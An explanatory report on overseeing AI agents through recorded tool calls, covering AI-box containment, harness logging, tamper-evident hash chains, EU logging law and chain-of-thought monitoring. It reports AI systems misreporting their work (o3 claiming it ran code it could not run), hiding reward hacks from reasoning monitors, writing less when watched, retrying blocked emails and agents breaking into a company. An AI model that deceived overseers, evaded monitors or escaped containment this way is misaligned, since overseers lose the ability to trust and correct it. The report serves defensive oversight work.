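# Recorded tool calls and the oversight of AI systems

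## Containing an AI system or connecting it to tools

A tool call is a structured request from an AI model that specifies a tool and its inputs. Other software reads the request and carries it out. AI systems that take actions, such as searching the web, editing a file or sending an email, usually do so through tool calls.

When an AI system calls a tool, the request passes through ordinary software that can keep a copy. People overseeing the system can read these copies later to find out what it did. But tools also let the system do things it otherwise couldn't, such as emailing someone's files to a stranger.

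Containment means limiting an AI system's risk by cutting it off from networks, tools and people. Connection means giving it access to networks and tools, and limiting the risk through permissions, records and monitoring. Early writing on very capable AI focused on containment, but the systems that companies later sold are connected.

### From text to action

A language model takes in text and produces text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an engineer at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes the steps. Software converts the incoming text, called the prompt, into tokens, which are integers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model computes further tokens from these, a few at a time, and software turns them back into text. The model's internal computation is arithmetic on a very large set of learned numbers (175 billion in the largest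 version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020) and leaves no readable text. Many models also write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This reasoning is readable, but it is a product of the computation and may or may not be a good guide to it.

A model can write an email but cannot send it by itself. *How tool use works*, a guide for developers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The software around the model, called the harness, reads its tool calls, runs them and returns the results. An agent is a model that a harness runs in a loop, so that it can take many steps towards a task.

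Suppose a user types "Find the plumber's March invoice and reply that I'll pay on Friday." The harness assembles a prompt from this request and descriptions of the available tools, such as tools for searching mail, opening a message and sending one. The model outputs a call to the search tool with the query "plumber invoice March". The harness runs the search on the mail server, adds the result, a list of two messages, to the end of the prompt, and runs the model again on the longer text. The model then outputs a call to open the second message, and the harness fetches it and adds it to the prompt. On the third run, the model outputs a call to the sending tool with an address, subject line and body. The harness sends the email, either immediately or after the user approves it, and adds a confirmation to the prompt. On the fourth run, the model outputs no tool call, only a sentence telling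 the user that the reply has been sent, and the loop ends.

In total, the model ran four times and made three tool calls, but it never accessed the mailbox directly. The harness also ends up holding the history more or less as a by-product, since each new prompt begins with the whole of the old one, as Bolin points out. A call record is the stored entry for one call, showing who made it, when, with what arguments and with what result. A transcript is the ordered record of the whole run, including messages, calls, results and sometimes the chain of thought. The transcript also includes the closing sentence to the user, but that sentence only describes the work, and it was the call to the sending tool that sent the email.

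What an agent can do, and how much of it people can see, depends heavily on software outside the model. *Codex as a platform* (Bonamy and Choi, 2026) reports that two changes to the harness, keeping the model's earlier reasoning and condensing long histories, raised one OpenAI model's score on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 from 13.3% to 38.3%. The application around the agent also determines which files and tools the agent can use, which actions need a person's approval and how people can observe its work.

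### Proposals to keep AI in a box

People were arguing about containment long before this software existed. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of machine intelligence, described his dispute with people who wanted to keep a new AI in sealed hardware, with a single channel to its programmers, until they were convinced it was safe. He answered that an AI well beyond human level would persuade someone to release it. He tested this by playing the AI in private online chats of at least two hours, with gatekeepers who were sure they would refuse to release it. He ran one test in March 2002 and another in July, and promised the gatekeeper $10 in the first and $20 in the second if he failed.

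*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) reports that Yudkowsky, playing the AI, persuaded gatekeepers to let him out, and that others later repeated the result. This is hard to interpret because the players agreed to reveal only the outcome, so nobody else can check what changed the gatekeepers' minds. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

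The protocol that Yudkowsky wrote up after the second test lets the person playing the AI decide what the gatekeeper finds when he says he is examining the AI's source code. Yudkowsky assumed that an advanced enough system could rewrite its own code and fake how its thoughts look. The protocol also gives examples of concessions that a real AI could obviously use to escape. One is an internet connection that can send only GET requests, the kind a browser sends to fetch a page.

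In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered a milder form of confinement, in which an "Oracle AI" can act on the world only by answering questions. They examined various methods of controlling such a system and concluded that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges.

Babcock and colleagues treated containment as an engineering problem. They had in mind researchers who would have to test an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person across most mental tasks, before understanding it. Testing whether such a system is safe could itself be dangerous. In their example, a system trained to get the highest possible score at Super Mario Brothers finds a bug in the game that lets it run its own code. It then finds a bug in the software that runs the game and escapes onto a server, all to raise its score.

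The proposed container would have to block every unintended channel, above all internet access. It would need tripwires, which are automatic checks that shut the system down when it misbehaves, and a way to restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards. The plan already included trustworthy records, since the container would have to keep the log files out of the system's control so that a programmer who looks inside sees what the system actually computed and not a version it has altered.

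Babcock and colleagues sorted the containment options by how much inconvenience they cause. Light containment is about as much trouble for a developer as adopting a software library. Heavy containment, such as letting the system answer only a few multiple-choice questions, severely limits what anyone can do with the system. They thought that the research of 2016 needed only light containment.

In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) describe containment as a tool for testing and developing AI systems with stronger safety properties, and say that it is not a long-term solution. They searched a public database of security flaws and found that every major sandboxing and virtualization product they examined had had a critical flaw within the previous two years. Even a system disconnected from the internet might tamper with its own tests or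 with the equipment that monitors it.

### Connected systems in practice

Meanwhile, developers had begun connecting AI systems to tools. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. The model could issue commands to search, follow a link, find a phrase in the page, quote a passage, scroll, go back or stop. Any other text counted as an invalid action and had no effect. In 56% of comparisons, human judges preferred the best version's answers to those written by people using the same browser.

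The WebGPT paper contains both sides of the later argument about connecting models to tools. It is much easier to understand how WebGPT arrives at an answer than how GPT-3 does, because anyone can inspect the entire browsing process. However, training rewarded references that human raters found convincing, which created an incentive to cherry-pick them. Live web access also creates risks for the user and for third parties. If the browser had been able to fill in forms, the model could have edited Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source, and training might have reinforced this behavior once the model had done it by chance. Nakano and colleagues judged the actual risk very low, since WebGPT could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links. They added that the burden of proof for giving a model web access should rise with its capabilities, even during training.

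In March 2023, OpenAI began offering consumers a model connected to tools. *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) announced tools from a dozen outside companies, including Expedia, Instacart and Slack, along with OpenAI's own web browser and code interpreter. The announcement refers to "significant new risks". Testers whom OpenAI had asked to attack the system found ways to send fraudulent and spam emails through plugins that lacked safeguards. They also found ways to carry out prompt injection, which means planting text for the model to read and follow as an instruction.

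OpenAI's safeguards borrowed a good deal from containment. The code interpreter ran behind a firewall with no internet access. The browser showed users which sites it had visited and could send only GET requests, which OpenAI said would reduce certain risks but not eliminate them. Yudkowsky had listed the same kind of connection in 2002 as an obvious way for a contained AI to escape, whereas OpenAI presented the GET-only limit as a safety feature. The two judgements don't strictly conflict, because he was imagining a mind far beyond any human's and OpenAI was releasing a chatbot.

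By late 2026 agents are everyday software. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had reached 10 million monthly users by the summer, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's secret weapon underneath Codex*, and the same harness also runs ChatGPT Work. In September OpenAI launched personal agents called dots, which *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, 2026) presented as a competitor to Meta's agent. On December 2 OpenAI extended them to Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives household examples that an agent with no outside connections could not carry out: catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looking for a better deal, or finding that a television bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less and starting a refund request once the user approves.

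These products still use containment, but only for some of an agent's actions. Bolin explains that the sandbox in Codex covers only the command-line tool that Codex itself supplies, while tools from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits. A single agent can therefore be sandboxed when it runs a command but unrestricted when it uses another tool.

### Visibility, reach and the uses of a record

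Part of the case for connecting an AI system to tools is the claim that people can inspect its tool calls in a way that they cannot inspect its internal computation. For example, people can read the address and the message in plain words in the call that answered the plumber, but the computation that produced the call is arithmetic, with no words to read.

However, the same calls also enlarge the system's action surface, which is everything it can read, change or send through its tools, including what others can induce it to do. A search for the plumber's invoice can also return a forged one, and the harness will add the forger's text to the prompt along with everything else.

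Tool calls are only one of the things an overseer can monitor. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) interviewed 25 experts for its 2026 study *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which lists a system's external actions alongside its internal activations, its chain of thought and its communication with other agents. Developers do examine internal activations, so they can see some of what happens inside a model. Monitoring actions shows what a model does but not how it reasons, and the experts disagreed about whether it will be enough to prevent harm when combined with the power to block or undo suspicious steps.

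One use of a tool call record is to stop an action before it happens. After the model produces a call and before the harness runs it, a person or a monitor can block it. A monitor is a program, often another model, that reads an agent's actions or reasoning and flags or blocks some of them. The refund that waits for the user's approval is an example of this kind of check. But the person or monitor must judge the call before its effects are known, while the agent waits. Bolin says an agent might make hundreds of calls in response to one request. Few users will read hundreds of approval notices carefully.

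Detecting an act soon after it happens demands less patience from everyone. Suppose a monitor reviews the day's calls that evening and finds that the reply about the invoice went to an address one letter away from the plumber's. The email can't be recalled, but the payment isn't due until Friday, so the user can still cancel it. This kind of detection is more useful when more of the harm can still be reversed, which may be most of it for a bank transfer and very little for a leaked password.

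Recorded tool calls also help people reconstruct what happened, perhaps months later. If the plumber never got the money, someone has to establish whether the wrong account number came from a forged invoice, the agent or the user. Speed hardly matters by then, but the record must be intact, and nobody with a motive to change it, including the agent, can have had the means to do so. An independent record helps, meaning one kept by a system that the agent cannot write to, such as the mail provider's own log. A system is auditable if others can establish afterwards what it did and who was responsible.

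A person can read one agent's recorded tool calls for one invoice in an afternoon, but some investigations involve far more material. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, after OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, outside researchers had six days to go through more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts. They relied heavily on AI agents to read them, including one that had taken part in the break-in.

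## How a tool call is made, recorded and protected from alteration

Every tool call passes through the harness, so the harness is a good place to record what an agent does. How useful the record is months later depends on what it includes and who could have changed it since.

### From request to record

To answer the plumber, the model outputs a tool call as text in a fixed format. Before any email is sent, the harness parses this text, separating the tool's name from the arguments, and checks both against its list of tools and the inputs each one accepts. If the model has made up a tool or left out the address, the harness returns an error and the model can try again.

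Next the harness checks whether this agent has permission to use this tool, and then runs the call, refuses it or asks the user. A mail agent might be free to search the mailbox but need approval for every message it sends.

If the call is allowed, the harness either runs the tool itself or passes the request to another program. Many products pass requests through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for requests between AI applications and tools. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, and SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes it as the de facto standard for connecting agents to business tools. In MCP, the harness is the client and the program that offers the tools is the server.

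*Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, sets out this exchange. The client sends a message with the tool's name, its arguments and an ID. The server must validate the arguments, and it replies with the same ID and either a result or an error. A result can report that the tool ran but failed, for instance because the model tried to book a flight for a date in the past. The harness normally passes such a failure to the model, which can correct the date. Sometimes the server needs something more from the user, such as a login name. The client then sends the call again under a new ID, so a single action can appear in a log as two requests.

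Finally, the harness adds the result to the prompt and writes the call record. A well-designed harness starts the record before it runs the tool and completes it afterwards. Otherwise, a crash after the tool sends an email but before the harness writes the record could leave the email unrecorded.

The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that clients log tool use for audit purposes and that a person always be able to deny a call. It marks both recommendations with "should" rather than "must", so a client that keeps no log can still conform to the protocol.

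### The fields of a call record

For the reply to the plumber, a harness might store something like this:

```
time:       2026-12-04 09:14:07 UTC
agent:      mail-assistant, acting for user 4471
request:    9c1e4b7a20d84f3f8a6b5d0e7c21f394
parent:     5b8e02d47a1c96f3
call ID:    call_7Qd2
tool:       send_email
arguments:  to: accounts@hartplumbing.example
            subject: March invoice
            body: I'll pay on Friday.
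approval:   user 4471, 09:14:05 UTC
result:     accepted by mail server, message 88213
```

An investigator can use the time to put this call in order with others and match it to entries in other systems' logs. The agent field identifies who acted and for whom, but its reliability depends on how that identity was checked. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a client can state its name and version with each request. The protocol's *Overview* (2026) says that the protocol does not verify these statements and warns against relying on them for security decisions. A login or secret key that the mail server has checked is much better evidence of identity.

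The request and parent fields connect the call to whatever caused it. Model Context Protocol (MCP) messages can carry a value called traceparent, which contains one identifier shared by every step of a request and another for the step that led directly to this one. An investigator can follow these links from the email back to the user's instruction to find the March invoice. The call ID alone may not be enough for this. MCP only requires an ID to differ from those of the sender's other unanswered requests, so the same ID can recur many times in a day.

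The tool, arguments and result fields describe the action itself, but current standards require little of this information. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common names for the data that programs report about their own operation, so that different monitoring products can read it. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists fields for a single tool execution. The only field it requires in every case is the type of operation, and it recommends including the tool's name. The arguments and the result are recorded only if a developer switches them on, and both carry a warning that they may contain sensitive information. Without them, the sample record would show that the sending tool ran at 09:14 but not who received the email or what it said.

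*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example of a log that shows a call to a database but omits the query and the data that came back, so nobody can reconstruct the action.

OpenTelemetry's list has no field for approval. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that is missing from every relevant entry, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent followed the rule. Logging more events of the same kind doesn't help. For example, if a rule requires the user's approval for every email, nobody can tell from a log without an approval field whether the user approved any of them.

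The log should also include refused calls. In another of their examples, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent tries again with different wording and gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell an ordinary message from a second attempt to get around the policy.

The conventions are unfinished. OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project had made no official release there by August 21. Two products that both follow OpenTelemetry can keep very different records of the same email.

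### Records from the agent, the harness and the service

The agent writes some of its own transcript, including its closing sentence to the user, the notes it saves and its chain of thought. This text may be wrong about what the agent did, and storing it safely doesn't make it true. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, log agents' reasoning along with their actions, but note that a compromised agent may deliberately record misleading reasoning to hide its intent.

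The harness writes the call records. It can copy the arguments directly from the request it is about to run, so the agent cannot send one email and have the harness record another. But the harness can only record what passes through it. If the agent uses a tool to run a script, the harness records the command that started the script, while the operating system can record each file the script opens and each connection it makes.

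The mail provider's log is an independent record that even the company running the agent cannot edit. It shows which message the server accepted, from which account and when. If the call record shows an email to the plumber and the provider's log does not, something is wrong with the harness or the tool.

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, similarly distinguishes two kinds of logging method. Some are part of the agent's own software, which gives them direct access to details such as prompts and plans. Others intercept traffic at a boundary, such as a network gateway or the operating system, and need no changes inside the agent.

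The July version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes it somewhat easier to record calls at a boundary. A server can mark arguments for the client to copy into the headers of a web request, where network equipment can read them without parsing the rest of the message. The protocol advises against marking passwords or personal data, since anyone operating that equipment can see them.

### Three conditions for a reference monitor

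In the early 1970s, security engineers worked out what a reliable checkpoint inside a computer needs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the work of a panel for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel assumed that one user was malicious and could write and run programs. An agent that has read an attacker's instructions is in a similar position, because it has legitimate access and can often run code.

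The panel proposed building such systems around a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks a program's list of permissions every time the program tries to use data, a device or another program. Anderson requires the monitor to be always invoked, tamper-proof, and small enough to analyze and test completely.

A commercial system of the time, which ran on the Honeywell 635 computer, failed all three. The hardware kept each user's program within its own area of memory, but to read or write data a program had to call on the operating system, most of which ran with this check suspended. Even if the operating system itself counted as the monitor, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many for anyone to verify, and testers had broken into it several times.

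Many harnesses would struggle to meet the requirement that the monitor is always invoked. The sandbox in Codex, for instance, does not cover outside tools. Under Anderson's rule, a program that is exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism and must also be tamper-proof and verifiable. By this standard, an outside tool server that sets its own limits needs as much scrutiny as the harness, and so does any script that can reach the network without passing through the harness again.

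Tampering is a practical concern with coding agents because their job is to edit files. If the permission list or the log is an ordinary file that the agent's account can write to, the agent can change it. The usual remedy is to keep both under a different account or on a different machine. In the design by Zhang and colleagues, agents can send events to an isolated logging environment but cannot read or change the events already recorded there. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues assume this protection works and do not test attacks on the log.

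A whole harness has trouble meeting the size condition because it also manages prompts, tools and the user's screen, but the part that checks permissions and writes the log can be a small separate program. A monitor that is a language model does not meet the condition, because nobody can test its answer to every possible input. A fixed rule can meet it, such as one that blocks any email to an address outside the user's contacts until the user approves.

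Even a perfect reference monitor can establish only that the agent is allowed to send email, not that a particular email is a good idea. If a forged invoice leads the agent to write to the wrong address, the call may pass every check.

### Append-only storage and hash chains

Append-only storage accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones. This protection depends on the system that enforces it, and an administrator with full control of the machine can often get around it. A hash chain can make changes detectable afterwards, though it doesn't prevent them.

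A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's fingerprint from that entry's content and the previous entry's fingerprint.

Suppose an agent pays three invoices, and the log shows payments of $180, $645 and $92. Real hash functions are too complicated to work through by hand, so this example uses a toy rule. Each entry's fingerprint is the last three digits of (amount + previous fingerprint) × 37. The first entry has no previous fingerprint, so the rule uses 0.

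| Entry | Amount | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $180 | (180 + 0) × 37 = 6,660 | 660 |
| 2 | $645 | (645 + 660) × 37 = 48,285 | 285 |
| 3 | $92 | (92 + 285) × 37 = 13,949 | 949 |

The second invoice was actually for $215, and someone who wants to hide the overpayment changes the amount in entry 2 from $645 to $215. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets (215 + 660) × 37 = 32,375, so the fingerprint should be 375, but the log has 285. If the forger also replaces 285 with 375, the fingerprint of entry 3 should be 279, because (92 + 375) × 37 = 17,279, but the log still has 949.

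The toy rule is easy to cheat, since a payment of $1,645 would have the same fingerprint as one of $645. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which processes the whole entry rather than just one number and is designed to make such matches infeasible to find.

But a forger who can rewrite the rest of the log can also change the last fingerprint to 279. The chain is then 660, 375, 279, and every calculation works, so an auditor who has only this file will find nothing wrong. To guard against this, the harness can sign each entry with a secret key, which the forger would then also need. Alternatively, someone outside can keep a copy of the latest fingerprint.

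*Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes Brian Kuan's small open-source package of the same name, which uses an outside witness in this way. The package keeps a hash-chained log of an agent's tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals. The witness periodically stores the number of entries and the latest fingerprint. If the witness in the example had stored 3 and 949, the rewritten chain ending in 279 would fail the comparison, and so would a chain with an entry missing. Changes to entries added since the witness last stored these values could still go unnoticed.

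Halo-record also shows how hard it is to meet all of Anderson's conditions at once. It has about 5,300 lines of code, few enough for a determined reviewer to read in full. But it runs inside the agent's own software, so an agent that can alter that software may be able to alter the recorder.

With a witness or a signature, a chain can show that nobody changed an entry after a certain point, but not that the entry was true when the harness wrote it. If the harness had recorded $215 from the start while the bank sent $645, the chain would protect the wrong amount. A chain also cannot reveal a payment that the harness never recorded. The bank statement would expose both problems because it is an independent record.

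### The state of current records and the cost of better ones

Few agent systems seem to protect their records this well. Nian and colleagues rank protection in four levels: none, append-only storage, hash chains and digital signatures. Digital signatures let outsiders verify a record without relying on the system that produced it. Only two of the approaches they reviewed had tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, likewise found little reporting of such protection in the 71 works they surveyed.

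Nian and colleagues say an auditor needs five things: protection against tampering, and the ability to establish what the agent did, in what context, whether it followed policy and who was responsible.

One argument that current systems fall short relies on a scan of six open-source agent projects by Agent Audit, a program that examines source code without running it. The scan produced 617 security findings, 269 of them rated critical. Of the 617 findings, 64% concerned tools that accept input from the model without validating it.

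The findings are possible security flaws and do not measure log quality, as Nian and colleagues acknowledge. Only 134 of them were in the program's highest confidence tier. The six projects also include research code such as Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation of characters in a small town, so they are weak evidence about commercial products in late 2026. Still, the link to record-keeping is plausible, because an agent with a tool that runs any command could use it to alter a log.

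More direct evidence on delay comes from tests of Aegis, a firewall that sits between the model and its tools. Before a call runs, Aegis scans the arguments for signs of danger and applies the operator's policies, then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also produces a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median added delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to produce its output, so a user would hardly notice the added delay. These figures exclude the time a person takes to review a held call, which would be far longer.

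In the same tests, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, an agent that makes 300 calls for one request would set off three or four false alarms. The records also showed which agent made each call more reliably than they showed the chain of people and agents that had passed the task along. But delay is not much of an obstacle to the basic job of checking calls and keeping tamper-evident records.

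Investigators can do much less without good records from the time. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in the text each agent generates, so that someone with the right key can later work out which agent wrote which part. In tests with groups of four to six agents, it attributed about 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, it achieved agent-level attribution of only 21% to 24%, compared with 0% to 4% for other methods. The method must be running before anything goes wrong, and it cannot repair an altered log or establish whether an agent followed a policy.

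### Legal duties and the privacy cost of full records

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The high-risk category includes uses such as hiring and credit scoring, as well as AI in some products that EU safety law already regulates. An assistant that answers a household's email would not normally count as high-risk.

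The logs have to help people identify risks and major changes, and monitor the system while it is in use. Among high-risk systems, Article 12 lists the fields that a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result. The article contains nothing about approvals of tool calls and doesn't require hash chains or signatures.

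Article 19, as given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. A provider is a company that develops a system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organizations that use a system in their work, according to the appliedAI Institute. According to datenschutz notizen, providers must also explain to deployers how to collect, store and interpret the logs, and must give authorities access to them on request.

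Both duties apply only to logs under the organization's own control, a limit that the law firm Taylor Wessing includes in its summary of the deployer's obligations. The evidence of what a connected agent did can be split among several companies, because the harness may run on the deployer's computers, the model on the provider's and the tool on a third company's. If the third company is neither a provider nor a deployer of the high-risk system, these articles don't require it to keep any logs.

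The EU has postponed these duties until December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The second date was previously August 2, 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Deciphering the EU AI Act*.

Some of the pressure to keep good records comes from customers. Kuan told Zorz that vendors adopt tamper-evident logs because the logs help them close deals, and that the AIUC-1 standard now requires such logs. He said the people trying Halo-record so far are mostly engineers and security researchers.

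Keeping transcripts for a long time puts privacy at risk. The transcript of the plumber task contains the user's reply and everything the search and the opened message returned, including other people's words and addresses. If the harness stores this for six months, it creates a second copy of part of the mailbox, which an employee could read or an intruder could steal.

This is one reason OpenTelemetry advises against recording the messages to and from a model by default. For developers who need the content, it suggests storing it in a separate system with its own access controls and putting only a reference in the main record.

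Halo-record goes further and never stores raw arguments, only a hash of each value and a redacted summary. If the user still has the email to the plumber, an auditor can hash it and confirm that it is the one the agent sent. If no copy survives, the auditor cannot recover the text from the hash. Hashing also gives weak protection to short, predictable values such as phone numbers, because an attacker can hash every possible number until one matches. The redaction looks for common formats of passwords and personal data, so it can miss a secret in an unusual format.

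Combining the two methods lets the operator delete private content without damaging the log. The harness puts a hash of the email in the chain and keeps the text in separate storage, where the operator can erase it when the retention period ends. After that, anyone who still has the email can prove that it matches the record, but nobody can read it from the log.

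## Why a recorded call shows more than computation inside the model

The case for overseeing an agent through its tool calls rests on three premises:

1. An agent can affect the outside world only through tool calls.
2. Each call is a separate item that a person can read.
3. The result of a call comes from outside the model.

If all three are true, an overseer can establish what the agent did without trusting the agent's account or understanding the arithmetic that produced the call. In the plumber example, the log shows that an email went to a particular address at 09:14, and it would show this even if the agent had told the user it sent nothing.

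Each premise is partly a fact about how developers build these systems and partly an assumption that can fail.

Only the harness can send an email, but the model's text also affects the people who read it. An agent that persuades a user to pay the wrong account has done harm without making a tool call. A flaw in the sandbox can also let an agent act without going through the harness, and one recorded call can start a script that takes a hundred actions.

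The harness has to parse every call, so each one is a separate item, but a person may not understand its arguments. A payment of $645 to a named plumber takes a few seconds to check, but a 2,000-line program that an agent passes to a command-line tool could take a day.

The results of a mailbox search come from the mail server, so the model cannot make them up. But results are no longer independent of the agent if it can change what the tool reads. For example, if a coding agent edits a program's tests and then runs them, the result "all tests passed" is partly its own work. Some tools are language models, which can make things up too. A genuine result can also mislead, as when the mail server returns a forged invoice.

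### Checking what an agent says it did

Suppose a user asks an agent when the local recycling center closes on Saturdays, and the agent answers "4 p.m." If the model recalled this from its training, the log contains only the question and the answer. The model computed the closing time from billions of learned numbers, and a reviewer has no source to compare it with.

If the agent searched first, the log also contains the query, the address of the page it opened and the text of that page, which gives the Saturday hours as 9 to 2. A reviewer can see within a minute that the agent misread the page. If the page had listed a 4 p.m. closing time but was three years old, the reviewer could see that too. Searching doesn't guarantee a correct answer, but it makes some wrong answers easy to catch.

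A log can also show that an action the agent reported never happened. If the agent adds "I checked the center's website" and the log contains no search, the statement is false. This only works if the log is complete. If some tools bypass the harness, the agent could have checked the website without leaving an entry.

In 2025 the research group Transluce reported that a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, often claimed to have run Python code when it had no tool for running code. When users questioned these claims, the model invented more details, including a laptop on which it said it had run the program. The list of tools available to the model was enough to show that the claims were false, without any examination of its internal computation.

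Developers now test for this problem before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests called "Coding Deception" and "Broken Search Tool" in its section on avoiding deceptive interactions with users. A broken search tool works well for this because the log will contain the error whatever the agent tells the user.

### Reading the internal computation

The alternative to reading a model's tool calls is to study its activations, the numbers it computes while it works. Interpretability researchers try to explain the model's behavior in terms of these numbers.

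Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break models down into understandable components and describe how those components together produce behavior. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3 that the team had moved to work that can help with safety now or within about 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Translating activations into text was going better. Anthropic already uses tools that do this in monitors for its own products, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

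Google DeepMind's team had similarly moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to work on specific safety problems a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

For now, activations provide partial evidence that is hard to check. Researchers can rerun a model on the same input and recover the activations, but no outside party has a record of what they represented. An investigator who doubts the record of a call to a bank, by contrast, can ask the bank for its statement.

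Activations may still provide information that call records cannot. Lindsey writes that investigations of unwanted behavior often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. A call record may show that an agent paid the wrong account, but not whether it misread the invoice or followed a forger's instruction. Lindsey adds that this work has become more urgent because models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

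### Reading the chain of thought

A chain of thought is much easier to read than a model's activations. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, report that misbehaving models often write things like "Let's hack", or write that they are transferring money because of instructions on a website. A call record would show the transfer but not the reason for it.

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, distinguish between a model's need to reason in writing and its tendency to do so. A model needs to when a task is too hard to do without writing out its reasoning. On easier tasks it may still write out its reasoning by habit. This habit helps an overseer but could disappear, for example if the model learns that a monitor reads what it writes. Even on a hard task, a model might write down only the harmless part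 of its reasoning.

How accurately the model's written reasoning reflects its computation depends a good deal on training. If developers reward only the final answer, training puts little pressure on the model to make its reasoning look acceptable. If they also penalize what the reasoning contains, the model may learn to stop mentioning a behavior while still doing it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which this seems to have happened. Cheng (2026) quotes the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong. A penalty for reward hacking, which means earning reward through shortcuts the developers did not intend, also affected the model's written reasoning. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that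 the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. Someone who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

This was one small run and not part of any production model. But in a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the case as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The hacks remained visible in the model's solutions. This is an advantage of examining what a model does, because the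 work can still be inspected after training changes how the model describes it.

Models can also leave things out of their reasoning on request. AISI told models to omit specified content while they reasoned. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following an explicit instruction, the tests measure whether they can do this, not how often they do it in practice. The same report says that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after OpenAI told them that a monitor was watching.

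### Opaque serial depth

A transformer, the standard model design, can do only a limited amount of reasoning without writing anything down. It produces each token by passing numbers through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers computed. To continue a calculation past the last layer, the model must write a token and start again from the first layer with that token as part of its input.

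Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure this limit in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do between one readable step and the next.

To measure it, they describe the computation as a circuit, a network of simple operations. Each operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. The depth of a circuit is the number of operations on the longest path from input to output. Many circuits can compute the same function, so the function's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit of practical size. They then mark certain points as readable, such as the tokens that a model writes, and take the greatest depth between them.

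Depth measures the longest chain of dependent steps in a circuit, not the total amount of work, so operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the circuit can add two pairs at once and then add the two sums. Adding 1,024 numbers takes only ten steps.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a tiny network with one input, two layers of four units each, and one output:

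| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | Apply a function | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | | | | 9 |

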